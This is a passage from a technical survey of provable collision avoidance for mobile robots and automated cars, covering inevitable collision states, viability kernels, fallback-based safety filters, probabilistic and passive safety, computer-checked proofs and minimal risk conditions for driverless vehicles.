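The competing methods were improved versions of ones that Fraichard had criticised in 2007. The time-varying dynamic window accounts for how the objects move while the robot is stopping. The non-linear velocity obstacle can handle objects moving along any known path, but still only within a time limit.

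The test took place in a simulated closed arena of 100 by 100 metres. Twenty-three disc-shaped objects moved along random closed loops at between 1 and 10 metres per second and did not try to avoid the robot. The robot was a disc that could accelerate in any direction, so it was easier to control than a car. Each method had five two-minute runs under identical conditions, with the objects' future movement known exactly for 1, 3 or 5 seconds ahead.

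| Knowledge of the future | Time-varying dynamic window | Non-linear velocity obstacle | ICS-Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 s | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 5 s | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

*Average number of collisions per two-minute run.*

Going from 3 to 5 seconds helped the dynamic window less than it helped the velocity obstacle, presumably because the dynamic window covers no more than the time the robot needs to stop. But Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard found that with a very long time limit, the velocity obstacle ruled out so many velocities that it became hard to find a permitted one.

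The zeros are encouraging but don't demonstrate absolute safety. Each comes from only ten minutes of driving, which is too little to exclude a true rate of one collision every few minutes. The theory doesn't guarantee zero collisions here either, because the method had only a few seconds of information about the future and the definition of an ICS requires all of it. With 1 second of information, ICS-Avoid had ten collisions, seven of them in a single run. The experiment does support the ranking, since all three methods had the same information and ICS-Avoid had the fewest collisions at every setting.

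### Deleting states until nothing changes

ICS-Avoid still depends on a person choosing the manoeuvres. An algorithm that the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994 computes the viability kernel without that choice. It starts with a grid of all collision-free states and deletes every state from which all available controls lead out of the grid. It repeats this on the remaining states until a pass deletes nothing.

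As an example, a robot drives towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is a whole number of metres, and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per second. At the start of each second it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second, and it then travels at the new speed for that second. A distance of zero or less is a collision.

- In the first pass, the program deletes speed 3 at distances of 1 and 2 metres, because even if the robot slows to 2 it reaches the wall within the second. It also deletes speed 2 at 1 metre.
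- In the second pass it deletes speed 3 at 3 metres. From there the robot can slow down and arrive at 1 metre with speed 2, but that state is already gone.
- The third pass deletes nothing, so the program stops.

At speed 3 the robot therefore needs at least 4 metres. The program computed this without being given braking as the right manoeuvre or a limit on how far ahead to look. Every remaining state has a control that leads to another remaining state, so the robot can keep choosing such controls forever.

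In the wall example, every move ends exactly on a grid point. In general, moves can end between grid points, and Saint-Pierre's algorithm accepts a move if it ends near enough to a surviving point. Near the edge of the safe region, it can therefore accept a state from which every actual move ends in collision. It also checks for collisions only at the end of each time step, so it can accept a move that cuts through the corner of a wall. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* corrects both faults by building the grid from the robot's possible moves, so that each one ends on a grid point, and by checking the whole path of each move for collisions. The computed kernel then lies inside the true one, so the only possible error is rejecting a safe state.

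Moving objects require time as an extra dimension of the grid, but a computer can only store times up to some limit $T$. Every trajectory eventually passes $T$ and leaves the grid, so the algorithm deletes every state. Its users can instead count a state at time $T$ as a success, but this shows only that the robot can stay safe until $T$.

A finite calculation can cover an endless future in two kinds of surroundings. If every moving object has stopped or left for good by time $T$, nothing relevant changes afterwards, so the program can stop the clock at $T$. If the objects repeat their movements every $T$ seconds, the program can reset the clock to zero at the end of each cycle.

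The paper tests this on a simulated point robot with limited speed and acceleration. One scene is a trash compactor, in which a moving wall closes on a fixed one and then stops. In another, a revolving door joins two rooms, and the robot can pass back and forth between them for ever. A third scene has no moving objects, but the robot has to keep moving through narrow corridors, too fast to turn in a circle. An algorithm that doesn't need a choice of evasive manoeuvres is most useful in this third scene, because it isn't obvious which ones to choose.

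On a laptop, the computation took 54 seconds for the corridors, 18 minutes for the revolving door and 27 minutes for the compactor. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of state and control variables, so the method suits surroundings that engineers know in advance. They must also know the surroundings exactly, because the kernel no longer applies if somebody leans on the revolving door and it stops halfway. A later paper, *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, extends the approach to robots that must satisfy other constraints besides avoiding collisions.

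### Learning the kernel in advance

A robot in unfamiliar surroundings can't wait 18 minutes for each new view. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a Berlin dissertation of October 2026, moves the slow calculation to the training of a neural network. The network learns a value function, which for fixed obstacles one can write as

$$V(x)=\max_{\tilde u}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(\tilde u(x,t)).$$

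Here $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside one. $V(x)$ is the smallest clearance the robot will have along its best trajectory. The robot can avoid collision if this value is positive, but the state is an ICS if it is negative. Reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that studies which states a system can reach, provides solved examples for training the network. The trained network can then produce a value function for whatever the robot currently observes, fast enough for its controller to use.

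The smallest clearance along a trajectory is never more than the clearance at its start, $\ell(x)$, so $V(x)=\ell(x)-r(x)$ for some nonnegative correction $r(x)$. In the dissertation, the robot measures $\ell(x)$ directly and the network predicts only $r(x)$, so even a bad prediction can't make a state inside a detected obstacle look safe.

The network can still make an inevitable collision state look safe by underestimating the correction. The robot in the earlier example approaches a thick wall at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall, the true correction is 10, so the value is 8 − 10 = −2. If the network predicts a correction of 7, the value is +1 and the robot carries on. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* had already objected to learned kernels for this reason: a misclassified state does little harm in a program that only speeds up planning, but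 it voids the guarantee of a safety filter.

Even so, in simulations and in experiments with real ground and flying robots, the learned functions avoided collisions better than geometric rules and hand-designed safety functions, particularly when objects moved or the planner had a short horizon. Most of the methods in the dissertation are restricted to simple robot models, because a grid-based program has to solve the training examples. The last method replaces the grid with a search over sequences of extreme controls. It handles systems with up to 13 state variables, compared with five for the car, but provides a learned approximation instead of a proof.

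### Safe states that a fallback rejects

Most runtime monitors still use a single fallback, and in April 2026 Kim and colleagues measured how limiting this is. They computed the viability kernel for a simple robot passing a round obstacle, then compared it with the states in which three fallback-based filters do not override the main controller. The main controller makes the robot follow a line on one side of the obstacle. The fallback steers it to a line on the other side and keeps it there.

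As the robot approaches the obstacle, the fallback would steer the robot into it. The main controller's path is clear, and the fallback's path will be clear too once the robot has passed. But a filter that requires an immediately usable fallback rejects the state. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The filter evaluates the main controller by what would happen if the fallback took over, instead of by what will happen if the main controller continues.

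The three filters differ in how soon the fallback has to work. Model predictive shielding, Bastani's method, requires it to work after one more time step under the main controller. The backup control barrier function keeps the robot in states from which the fallback would work immediately, and adjusts the main controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the command if the main controller can safely continue until at least one of them before the fallback takes over.

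Gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, because the switching times it tries include one time step. Kim and colleagues prove the same for the backup control barrier function, except for states on the boundary of that function's accepted set. In the narrow hallway with the side pocket, the main controller ran 87.5 per cent of the time under gatekeeper, compared with 55.3 per cent under model predictive shielding and 28.8 per cent under the barrier function.

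The problem also arises in a second simulation, in which a car drives at 10 metres per second in an empty lane of an ordinary road. Its fallback is to move to another empty lane, which means crossing a lane with a moving vehicle in it. The car can safely drive straight on, and under gatekeeper it did so in all five trials. The other two filters made it change lanes unnecessarily.

Gatekeeper's advantage comes with a risk that depends on how far the model of the future can be trusted. When it accepts a state because the fallback will work in six seconds, the car may have no working fallback until then. If another vehicle does something unexpected in that time, the car lacks the protection that a stricter filter would have kept. The monitor must also be able to simulate what the main controller will do until the switch. Kim and colleagues add that gatekeeper still depends on a good fallback,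 and that with too short a search it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

### Probabilities in place of certainty

All these methods require knowing how the objects will move, and nobody knows that about pedestrians. If an engineer assumes the worst, that each person may walk in any direction at top speed, the region a person might occupy is a disc that grows without limit. Bautin, Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2010), in another paper called *Inevitable collision states*, point out that every state is then an ICS, even standing still, because the discs eventually cover the robot's position. A strict checker therefore cannot distinguish good moves from bad ones, and a robot that makes only moves it can prove safe will spend most of its time waiting.

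Bautin and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. For each manoeuvre they estimate the chance of a collision from a probabilistic forecast of where the objects will be, and they assign the state the lowest of these chances:

$$P_{\mathrm{ICS}}(s)=\min_{\tilde u\in\mathcal U} P(\text{collision if the robot follows } \tilde u \text{ from } s).$$

They stop looking ahead once the forecast has become uniform, because it then contains no information about where anyone is. Their first algorithm adapts the map-drawing checker and needed a lot of computation, since it computes probabilities for many states that don't need checking. The second is much more practical because it starts from the state being checked and simulates the manoeuvres forwards.

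They call this the probability that the state is an ICS, but it measures the risk the robot runs if it commits to a manoeuvre now, without waiting to see how the objects move. Suppose a person ahead is equally likely to step left or right, and the robot can only swerve left or right. Either swerve has a 50 per cent chance of a collision, so the formula gives 50 per cent. But in both possible futures one of the swerves avoids the person, so the state is never an ICS.

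Althoff and colleagues define a similar quantity, the probabilistic collision state, and compute it for braking manoeuvres in various directions. At each time step they count only the object most likely to hit the robot, then multiply the probabilities of avoiding a collision at each step. If three people each independently have a 10 per cent chance of hitting the robot in one step, the method counts 10 per cent, though the true risk is about 27 per cent. They therefore describe their result as a lower bound on the risk. But the multiplication treats successive steps as independent, which can make the figure too high, because a person who has missed the robot in one step will probably miss it in the next. The figure seems better suited to comparing manoeuvres than to estimating how often the robot will hit somebody.

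The model can also let people react. Each person brakes or turns to avoid the robot, using on average half of the maximum possible effort. In one simulated encounter with three people, the collision probability was 40 per cent if nobody reacted and 18 per cent if they did. Across the random encounters, the reduction depended on how far away the people started, and averaged 48 per cent at the most favourable distance. Because the effort people make is assumed rather than measured, these figures show how much the collision probability depends on that assumption and are not evidence of how pedestrians behave.

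A probabilistic checker cannot guarantee safety. Even if its model of the future is perfect, a state it approves may carry some chance of a crash, and the overall risk grows with each encounter. A robot that accepts a 1 per cent risk of hitting somebody in each of a hundred independent encounters has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

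## A robot that sees only part of a crowd: passive and passive friendly safety

Designers who use a probabilistic checker still aim for no collisions, but without certainty. They can instead choose a weaker safety goal that they can guarantee. This makes most sense for robots that work among strangers, because such a robot cannot reliably predict where people will go and usually cannot see all of them.

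### Why no state is safe forever

If the designers know only a person's top speed, the places where the person may be form a steadily growing disc, as in the worst case that Bautin and colleagues considered. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) builds its model of the future from such discs. With time as a third dimension, each growing disc becomes a cone standing on its tip. If the person's acceleration is also limited, the cone is narrower at first but still widens without end.

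People whom the robot cannot see need the same treatment. A range sensor shows free space up to the nearest surface in each direction, or to the limit of its range. Somebody may be standing just beyond the border of this space, round a corner or behind a van. Bouraine and colleagues therefore place a growing disc on every point of the border. If the sensor cannot tell a wall from a person standing still, they place discs on the wall too. The model can leave out anything further away, because it would have to cross the border before reaching the robot.

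In one of their simulations, the sensor range is 80 metres and objects move at up to 15 metres per second. On open ground, the robot initially knows that a disc with a radius of 80 metres is free. The radius shrinks by 15 metres every second, so after 5.3 seconds no space is known to be free. Any trajectory lasting longer than that, including standing still, may end in a collision. New measurements will usually show more free space, but the robot cannot rely on them. Under this model, every state is therefore an ICS.

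Stronger assumptions would restore absolute safety. Bouraine and colleagues cite one result that requires the robot's top speed to be a multiple of the objects' top speed. Another requires objects to appear no closer than a "threat horizon", a distance that depends on their number, size and speed. Such conditions rarely hold outside the laboratory, for example when a delivery robot shares a street with faster cyclists or a person steps out of a doorway a metre away.

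In his 2015 paper on safety among people, Fraichard considers only collisions that result from a wrong decision, setting aside broken hardware, software bugs and errors of perception. He concludes that even then, nobody can guarantee absolute safety. His motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", by which he means that designers should pick a weaker property that they can prove and state the conditions under which it holds.

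### Passive safety and a horizon of two seconds

Passive safety is the guarantee that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest when it does. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, turned this into a condition that a program can check. They defined a Braking ICS as a state from which every braking manoeuvre leads to a collision before the robot has stopped. Write $\mathcal U_b(x)$ for the set of braking manoeuvres available in state $x$, and $t_b$ for the time that a manoeuvre $\tilde u$ takes to bring the robot to rest. In the notation used earlier for an ICS, $x$ is a Braking ICS if and only if

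$$\forall \tilde u \in \mathcal U_b(x)\;\; \exists t\in[0,t_b)\;\; \exists i:\quad A(\tilde u(x,t))\cap B_i(t)\neq\emptyset .$$

The definition of an ICS covers all trajectories and collisions at any later time. The version for passive safety covers only trajectories that end in a stop, and only collisions before the stop. A checker therefore has to simulate the surroundings only until its slowest braking manoeuvre has finished, instead of over Fraichard's infinite horizon.

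The useful properties of ICS still hold. In particular, a program that tries only some of the braking manoeuvres errs on the side of caution, so Bouraine and colleagues could adapt the 2008 map-drawing checker. Their version tries nine manoeuvres for a car, each with the brakes fully on and a different rate of steering.

With their numbers, the shorter horizon makes a large difference. A robot that drives at 15 metres per second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in

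$$\frac{15}{7}\approx 2.1\text{ s},\qquad \text{after}\quad \frac{15^2}{2\cdot 7}\approx 16\text{ m}.$$

In the same time, an unseen object that starts from the edge of the view covers 32 metres. Together they cover 48 of the 80 metres between them, so the robot stops well before they could meet. (This ignores the size of the robot and the object, each a disc with a radius of 2.5 metres.) If the object keeps coming, it hits the stationary robot about two seconds later, a collision that passive safety permits.

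Often the robot can see less far. For a border point at distance $d$ straight ahead, the condition is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{Vv}{b}<d,$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its deceleration and $V$ the top speed of the objects. If a parked lorry limits the view to 20 metres, the robot has to slow to about 7.5 metres per second, half its top speed. It then needs 4 metres to stop, while somebody who drives out from behind the lorry covers the other 16.

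A wall that might be a moving object restricts the robot even more. One metre from such a wall, the robot must be able to stop within a fifteenth of a second, so its speed must stay below about half a metre per second, even if it is driving parallel to the wall. A sensor that can recognise fixed objects removes this restriction, and the model can use that information.

### The PassAvoid algorithm and its proof

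Bouraine and colleagues built a navigation method called PassAvoid on the checker. It chooses a new command at fixed intervals, as follows:

1. Build the model of the future from the latest measurement.
2. Find the braking manoeuvres that would bring the robot to rest from its present state without a collision. Put the first command of each on the list of permitted commands.
3. Sample other commands for accelerating, braking and steering. Simulate each for one interval. Add it to the list if the robot hits nothing during the interval and does not end up in a Braking ICS.
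4. Choose any command from the list.

Step 2 serves the same purpose in PassAvoid as the opening moves of the tested manoeuvres did in ICS-Avoid. It requires the checker to consider only braking manoeuvres that hold each command constant for a whole interval, because the robot cannot change its command mid-interval.

The proof uses the same induction as the fallback guarantee, with braking as the fallback and the states of rest as the invariant set $T$. The robot starts at rest, which is never a Braking ICS. Whenever it has a collision-free braking manoeuvre, it can execute the first command and the remaining commands will still bring it to rest without a collision. The list therefore always contains at least one command, and step 3 has checked any others.

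The quadrotor's designers had to show that its resting place would stay clear of obstacles. Passive safety removes this requirement by redefining harm so that a stationary robot counts as safe wherever it stands and whatever happens to it.

The induction also requires the previously approved manoeuvre to remain valid after each new measurement. Growing discs meet this requirement if the speed limit is correct, because anyone seen in the new measurement must have been inside one of the old discs, so the new discs lie within the old ones. Firoozi, Mir and colleagues (2022) prove this in *OA-MPC* for a planner that handles people hidden from view. If the model instead predicted that each person would walk straight on, someone who turned could invalidate a manoeuvre that the robot had just approved.

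Firoozi and colleagues require each planned trajectory to end in a stop. In normal driving the robot never carries out that stop, because it replaces the plan at the next time step. They tested the planner in simulation and on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot.

PassAvoid only searches for the next permitted command. It does not steer towards a goal, and it may drive the robot into a place where something will hit it, when a method that plans further ahead would have avoided that place. A follow-up paper, *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, addresses this with a planner that repeatedly computes part of a route to the goal and keeps every part passively safe.

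### A compactor and a blind crowd

Bouraine and colleagues tested PassAvoid on a simulated car that could reverse this time. They had PassAvoid prioritize commands that kept the car moving, because it could otherwise have met its guarantee by braking the car to a stop and leaving it there.

In the first test, the car can move only along a line between a fixed object and one that is coming towards it. Both the car and the moving object have a top speed of 20 metres per second. The car first drives towards the moving object, then slows down, stops and backs away until the fixed object behind it forces it to brake again. Seven seconds after the start, the moving object crushes the car against the fixed one. The car is at rest at that moment, as the theorem requires.

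No method could have prevented the collision, because the car's initial state was an ICS. A checker for absolute safety would have rejected every command from the beginning, giving no basis for choosing among them. PassAvoid at least ensured that the car was at rest when it was hit. In the simulation, the moving object then passed through the car, which drove on.

The second test puts the car among 22 moving discs with a top speed of 15 metres per second. The discs don't react to anything around them, and each is 5 metres across, closer in size to a van than to a pedestrian. PassAvoid had no information about their future paths. In several runs, the car was at rest whenever a disc collided with it.

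The test agrees with the theorem, but Bouraine and colleagues do not give the number of runs or collisions, so it does not show how often a passively safe car gets hit. In a conference version, *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (2012), Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi describe the simulations as a proof of concept and the formal proof as the important result. They concede that a viewer of their video may think PassAvoid could avoid collisions better.

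On a laptop of the time, the checker needed 49 milliseconds for a state with 4 objects and 138 milliseconds with 22. The paper described these times as encouraging and predicted that better code would reduce them. But PassAvoid has to check one state for every command it samples, so that program was too slow to drive a real car at the simulated speeds. Checking ten commands among 22 objects would take about 1.4 seconds, and a car at top speed travels 21 metres in that time.

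### What the guarantee is worth

A robot at rest has a braking time $t_b$ of zero, so the interval $[0,t_b)$ is empty and the robot cannot be in a Braking ICS, even while something is hitting it. A robot that never leaves its charging station is therefore passively safe, and so is one that stops in front of a cyclist half a second before the cyclist would reach it.

The guarantee can still make a crash less severe. If the robot and an object each move at 15 metres per second and meet head-on, they collide at 30 metres per second. If the robot has stopped, they collide at 15, and the energy that goes into the crash is a quarter as large. Firoozi and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is at fault and will probably not suffer a major injury. This seems right for a pedestrian, but a motorcyclist can die by hitting a stationary car.

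Bouraine and colleagues show that no collisions would occur if every moving object were passively safe. A passively safe object is at rest whenever it is in a collision, but two objects can collide only if at least one of them is moving. Fraichard adds that people, too, can reasonably be expected to try to avoid collisions.

Trying to avoid collisions is a weaker condition than passive safety, though, at least under the growing-disc model. Passive safety requires a driver to be able to stop before any other vehicle could arrive, even one that suddenly turned straight toward the driver. Nobody drives like this on a two-lane road, where drivers pass oncoming cars at full speed with a metre or two between them because they trust one another to stay in lane. The theorem therefore applies to a fleet of robots that all follow the rule, but a robot among people still depends on their goodwill and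 skill.

### A robot on a railway track

Others may be unable to avoid hitting a robot even if it has stopped. Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, who were developing an automated car called SmartTer in Zürich, give an example in *Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2008). They imagine a robot whose route to its goal leads along or across a railway track. Passive safety lets the robot drive onto the track in front of a train, because it would have time to stop before the train hit it. But the train cannot stop in time, however hard it brakes.

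Suppose the train travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 30 seconds and 450 metres to stop. The robot crosses at 1 metre per second and can halt in half a second, during which the train covers 15 metres. The robot is therefore passively safe on the track when the train is 20 metres away. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, write that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

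Maček and colleagues therefore define a second level, passive friendly safety, which guarantees that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest and the other object had time to stop. Let $T_b$ be the robot's braking time and $T_{ob}$ the longest braking time of any moving object around it. A state is safe at this level if at least one braking manoeuvre from it stays collision-free until $T_b+T_{ob}$, so the robot must remain untouched after stopping for as long as the slowest-braking object would need to stop.

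They admit that this definition is conservative. In the example, the track around the robot has to stay clear for 30.5 seconds. A train modelled as continuing at full speed covers 915 metres in that time. A train that starts braking when the robot stops travels only 465 metres between the moment the robot starts braking and its own stop. A definition based on distance therefore requires about half the distance here that one based on time does.

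Friendly safety, unlike passive safety, assumes that the other parties want to avoid a collision and that the robot knows how well they can brake. A driver who has fallen asleep violates the first assumption, and a cyclist with worn brake pads may violate the second. Maček and colleagues describe a safety check for their own planner that tests only for passive safety. An extended version, *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, keeps that check and shows the planner at simulated junctions, in a traffic lane and in a car park.

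The example of the robot on a line shows how the levels of safety differ. If the robot is moving at 10 metres per second and the object is 22 metres away, approaching at 5 metres per second, a collision is inevitable if the object never slows down. But the robot can brake to rest while the object is still 2 metres away, so its state is passively safe.

Those 2 metres are not enough for the object to stop in. If it brakes as hard as the robot can, it needs 2.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, even if it reacts the instant the robot comes to rest. The state is therefore not passively friendly. The object could have stopped by braking slightly earlier, while the robot was still rolling, but passive friendly safety is defined without assuming that it would.

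| Guarantee | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Passive safety | 20 m |
| Passive friendly safety, object reacts at once | 22.5 m |
| Passive friendly safety, object reacts after 1 s | 27.5 m |
| Absolute safety, robot can reverse at 5 m/s | 22.5 m |
| Absolute safety, robot can reverse at only 4 m/s | no gap is enough |

The figure of 22.5 metres appears twice for a reason. The formula for absolute safety, with $w$ for the object's speed and $a$ for the robot's acceleration, expands to

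$$\frac{(v+w)^2}{2a}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+\frac{vw}{a}+\frac{w^2}{2a}.$$

The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is how far the object travels meanwhile. The third is the distance needed to cancel the object's approach, either by the robot backing away or by the object braking. This distance is the same in both cases if the robot and the object can accelerate equally hard. Friendly safety relies on the object to brake. That helps most in the bottom row of the table, where the robot is too slow to get away but the object could easily stop.

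### Proofs checked by a computer

In the journal version of their article, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) describe PassAvoid as validated only in simulation, although Bouraine and colleagues had also given a proof on paper. Mitsch and colleagues do go further, because the theorem prover KeYmaera X has checked almost all of their proofs step by step, and its predecessor checked the rest. Their proofs also cover friendly safety, delays in the robot's reactions and, for passive safety, errors in its sensors.

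A hybrid program describes the robot and its surroundings. The controller acts at separate moments, and differential equations govern the motion in between. Where the designers do not know what will happen, the program chooses arbitrarily, so a theorem about all its runs covers every possibility. An obstacle, for example, may pick any direction and any speed up to $V$, and may change both instantly. The robot may pick any curve that passes a distance test, and it can always brake. The result therefore holds for every control algorithm that respects the test. It also holds for all values of quantities such as $V$, because they remain symbols in the proof.

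Let $s$ be the robot's speed, $b$ its braking deceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two of its decisions. For friendly safety, let $b_o$ be the least deceleration the obstacle can achieve and $\tau$ its longest reaction time. The table gives the distance a robot needs if it holds its speed until the next decision. The numbers are for a robot and an obstacle that both move at 15 metres per second and brake at 7 metres per second squared, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ seconds and $\tau = 1$ second.

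| Level | Separation needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety (obstacles never move) | $\frac{s^2}{2b}+\varepsilon s$ | 17.6 m |
| Passive safety | $\frac{s^2}{2b}+\frac{Vs}{b}+\varepsilon(s+V)$ | 51.2 m |
| Passive friendly safety | $\frac{s^2}{2b}+\frac{Vs}{b}+\varepsilon(s+V)+\frac{V^2}{2b_o}+\tau V$ | 82.3 m |

If the robot speeds up between decisions, it needs more room, because it covers more ground and then has to lose the extra speed as well. With acceleration $A$, the term $\varepsilon(s+V)$ becomes

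$$\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(s+V)\right).$$

The 82.3 metres in the last row is more than the 80-metre range of the sensors that Bouraine and colleagues simulated. A robot with those sensors could drive at top speed on open ground and be passively safe, but for passive friendly safety it would have to slow to just under 14.5 metres per second.

At low speeds, passive friendly safety requires relatively more clearance than passive safety. The two terms that make up the obstacle's stopping distance do not contain $s$, so the robot cannot reduce them by driving slowly. For example, a museum visitor who walks at 1.5 metres per second, reacts within half a second and slows down at 2 metres per second squared needs 1.3 metres to stop. A passively safe robot guide may drive slowly almost up to the visitor, since it can halt at once. A passively friendly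 one may not move at all while anybody is within 1.3 metres, so in a busy gallery it would be stationary for much of the day.

The theorem on friendly safety has two parts. First, a moving robot always keeps at least the obstacle's stopping distance between itself and the obstacle. Second, once the robot is at rest, an obstacle at that distance has at least one way to stop without touching the robot. Here Mitsch and colleagues replace the obstacle that can stop instantly with one that has to brake, since otherwise the result would be trivial. They also have it brake in a straight line, because a car should not have to change lanes to get around a robot. Friendly safety requires only that the obstacle can stop, and the theorem establishes this.

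A stationary robot does not automatically pass this test, because the proof requires that the obstacle have enough room at the outset. Putting the robot on the track in front of the train, for example, violates the theorem's conditions before the robot has moved. But if the robot has stopped with enough room and a person then walks up to it, the robot still counts as safe under the theorem.

The proofs assume that the robot drives forwards along curves, that its brakes achieve at least $b$ and that no obstacle exceeds $V$. Further theorems allow for imperfect equipment. If the robot knows its position only to within half a metre, it needs half a metre more room. If it is unsure of its speed, it must assume the highest speed consistent with the measurement. Poor grip adds more distance. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the stopping distance in the example doubles to 32 metres. The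 basic distance for passive safety, before any allowance for delay, rises from 48 metres to 96, which is again beyond the range of the sensors.

The proof cannot show that a real robot and its surroundings fit the model, so Mitsch and colleagues derive a monitor from the verified model. While the robot is running, the monitor compares sensor readings and commands with the model, and stops the robot or cuts its power if they don't match. The monitor can detect a motorcycle moving faster than $V$, but by then the robot may no longer have the room that the proof guarantees when obstacles stay within $V$.

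### Objects from behind, and getting anywhere

Passive safety works poorly on a road when another vehicle follows closely. Suppose a robot drives at 15 metres per second and a car follows 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the robot brakes and the car does not, the car hits the robot before the robot has stopped. Under the growing-disc model, the robot is in a Braking ICS, even though it would be safe if it kept driving. PassAvoid would have prevented this situation by slowing the robot down as the car closed in, which would have held up the traffic behind.

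Mitsch and colleagues propose passive orientation safety for such places. The robot is responsible only for obstacles within its field of vision, and it must be able to stop inside the area it could see when it chose its curve. A vehicle that comes from outside that area has to avoid the robot. This matches the usual expectation that drivers are responsible for what is in front of them.

How well the division of responsibility works depends on what everyone can see. Two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow strip ahead may both obey the rule and still collide when their paths cross. Mitsch and colleagues note that no collisions occur if every vehicle takes responsibility for the full 180 degrees ahead of it. Lane markings that keep the paths apart also prevent collisions, as long as the robots can see them.

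A controller that never moves would satisfy every theorem so far, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a safe robot can make progress. One theorem shows that it can reach a waypoint on a straight, empty lane, and another that it can cross an intersection while a second vehicle crosses its path. The second theorem assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because a vehicle that stopped in the middle could block the intersection forever. A passively safe robot could not guarantee that minimum speed, because its safety depends on being free to stop anywhere, including in the middle of an intersection.

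## Automated cars that stop in the wrong place

Automated cars work on much the same principle as passively safe robots. When something goes wrong the car stops, and its designers treat the stopped car as safe. This has failed in San Francisco, where robotaxis have stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes and blocked other road users. In October 2023, one made a pedestrian's injuries much worse by driving on after it had stopped.

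### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. The standard defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

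J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car needs no such person, as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for, such as one city or one type of road. A level 4 car, such as a driverless robotaxi, must therefore reach the minimal risk condition on its own.

J3016 does not specify where the car should stop. Depending on what has failed and on the surroundings, the car may stop in its current path, leave the active traffic lanes first, or drive back to its depot. If the driving system has broken down completely, for example because both the main and backup power failed, a simpler mechanism stops the car wherever it is. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count the result as a minimal risk condition. Two cars stopped in the same lane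 with their hazard lights flashing may therefore be classified differently, depending on which component applied the brakes.

The document isn't quite consistent about whether a stop in the car's path can count as a minimal risk condition. Under the definition it can, but a passage on passengers who pull an emergency lever treats such a stop as the alternative to one.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), proposed separating the two meanings. The attainable condition is the best that the driving system can achieve with whatever still works. The expected condition is the best that a fully working driving system could achieve in the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both definitions.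 If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best it can still do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder. In Smith's terms, the driving system has then failed, even if stopping there was the right choice.

Smith argues that without this distinction, level 4 becomes a tautology. If a system's minimal risk condition is whatever it can achieve, then a system that can only brake in its own lane always achieves it and so qualifies as level 4. Yet a system that merely stops when its driver fails to respond, without reliably reaching the shoulder, is the textbook example of level 3.

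### The case for stopping

Engineers had good reasons to end nearly every fallback with a stop. A parked car with its brake on needs no sensors, computers or engine power to stay where it is, so it remains stopped despite almost any failure that might have caused the stop. Driving elsewhere requires abilities that the car may have just lost.

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second when its cameras fail. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within 17 metres, on a stretch of its own lane that the cameras captured just before they failed. A three-second lane change to the shoulder covers 39 metres, partly in a lane that another car may have entered since the last image. Stopping in the lane may well be safer, at least for the first minute.

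A stopped car hits nobody, and Fraichard recommends passive safety for self-driving cars too. Drivers are also generally expected by law to be able to stop behind whatever is in front of them. Zhao and colleagues point out that, at level 3, a manoeuvre such as braking, stopping and turning on the hazard lights can partly free the automated system from liability if the human driver does not take over.

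### A stop that a computer can verify

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, of the Technical University of Munich, worked out how a car can check while driving that it will always be able to reach such a stop. In 2018 Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, defined what they call an invariably safe set. Let $F(t)$ contain the states in which the car, at time $t$, touches no place that another road user could occupy by then. The invariably safe set is

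$$S(t)=\{x\in F(t): \text{some control law keeps the car in } F(t') \text{ for all } t'>t\}.$$

This resembles the viability kernel, except that it treats every other road user as occupying all the positions they could legally reach.

The computation runs backwards from a state that everybody accepts as safe. Pek and Althoff take this state from the traffic rules, under which a car is safe if it is standing still behind a stopped vehicle, in a part of the lane where stopping is permitted. They then step back a short time, collect all states from which the car can reach that standstill without a collision, and repeat the process from the states they have collected. By induction, every state they collect is safe indefinitely.

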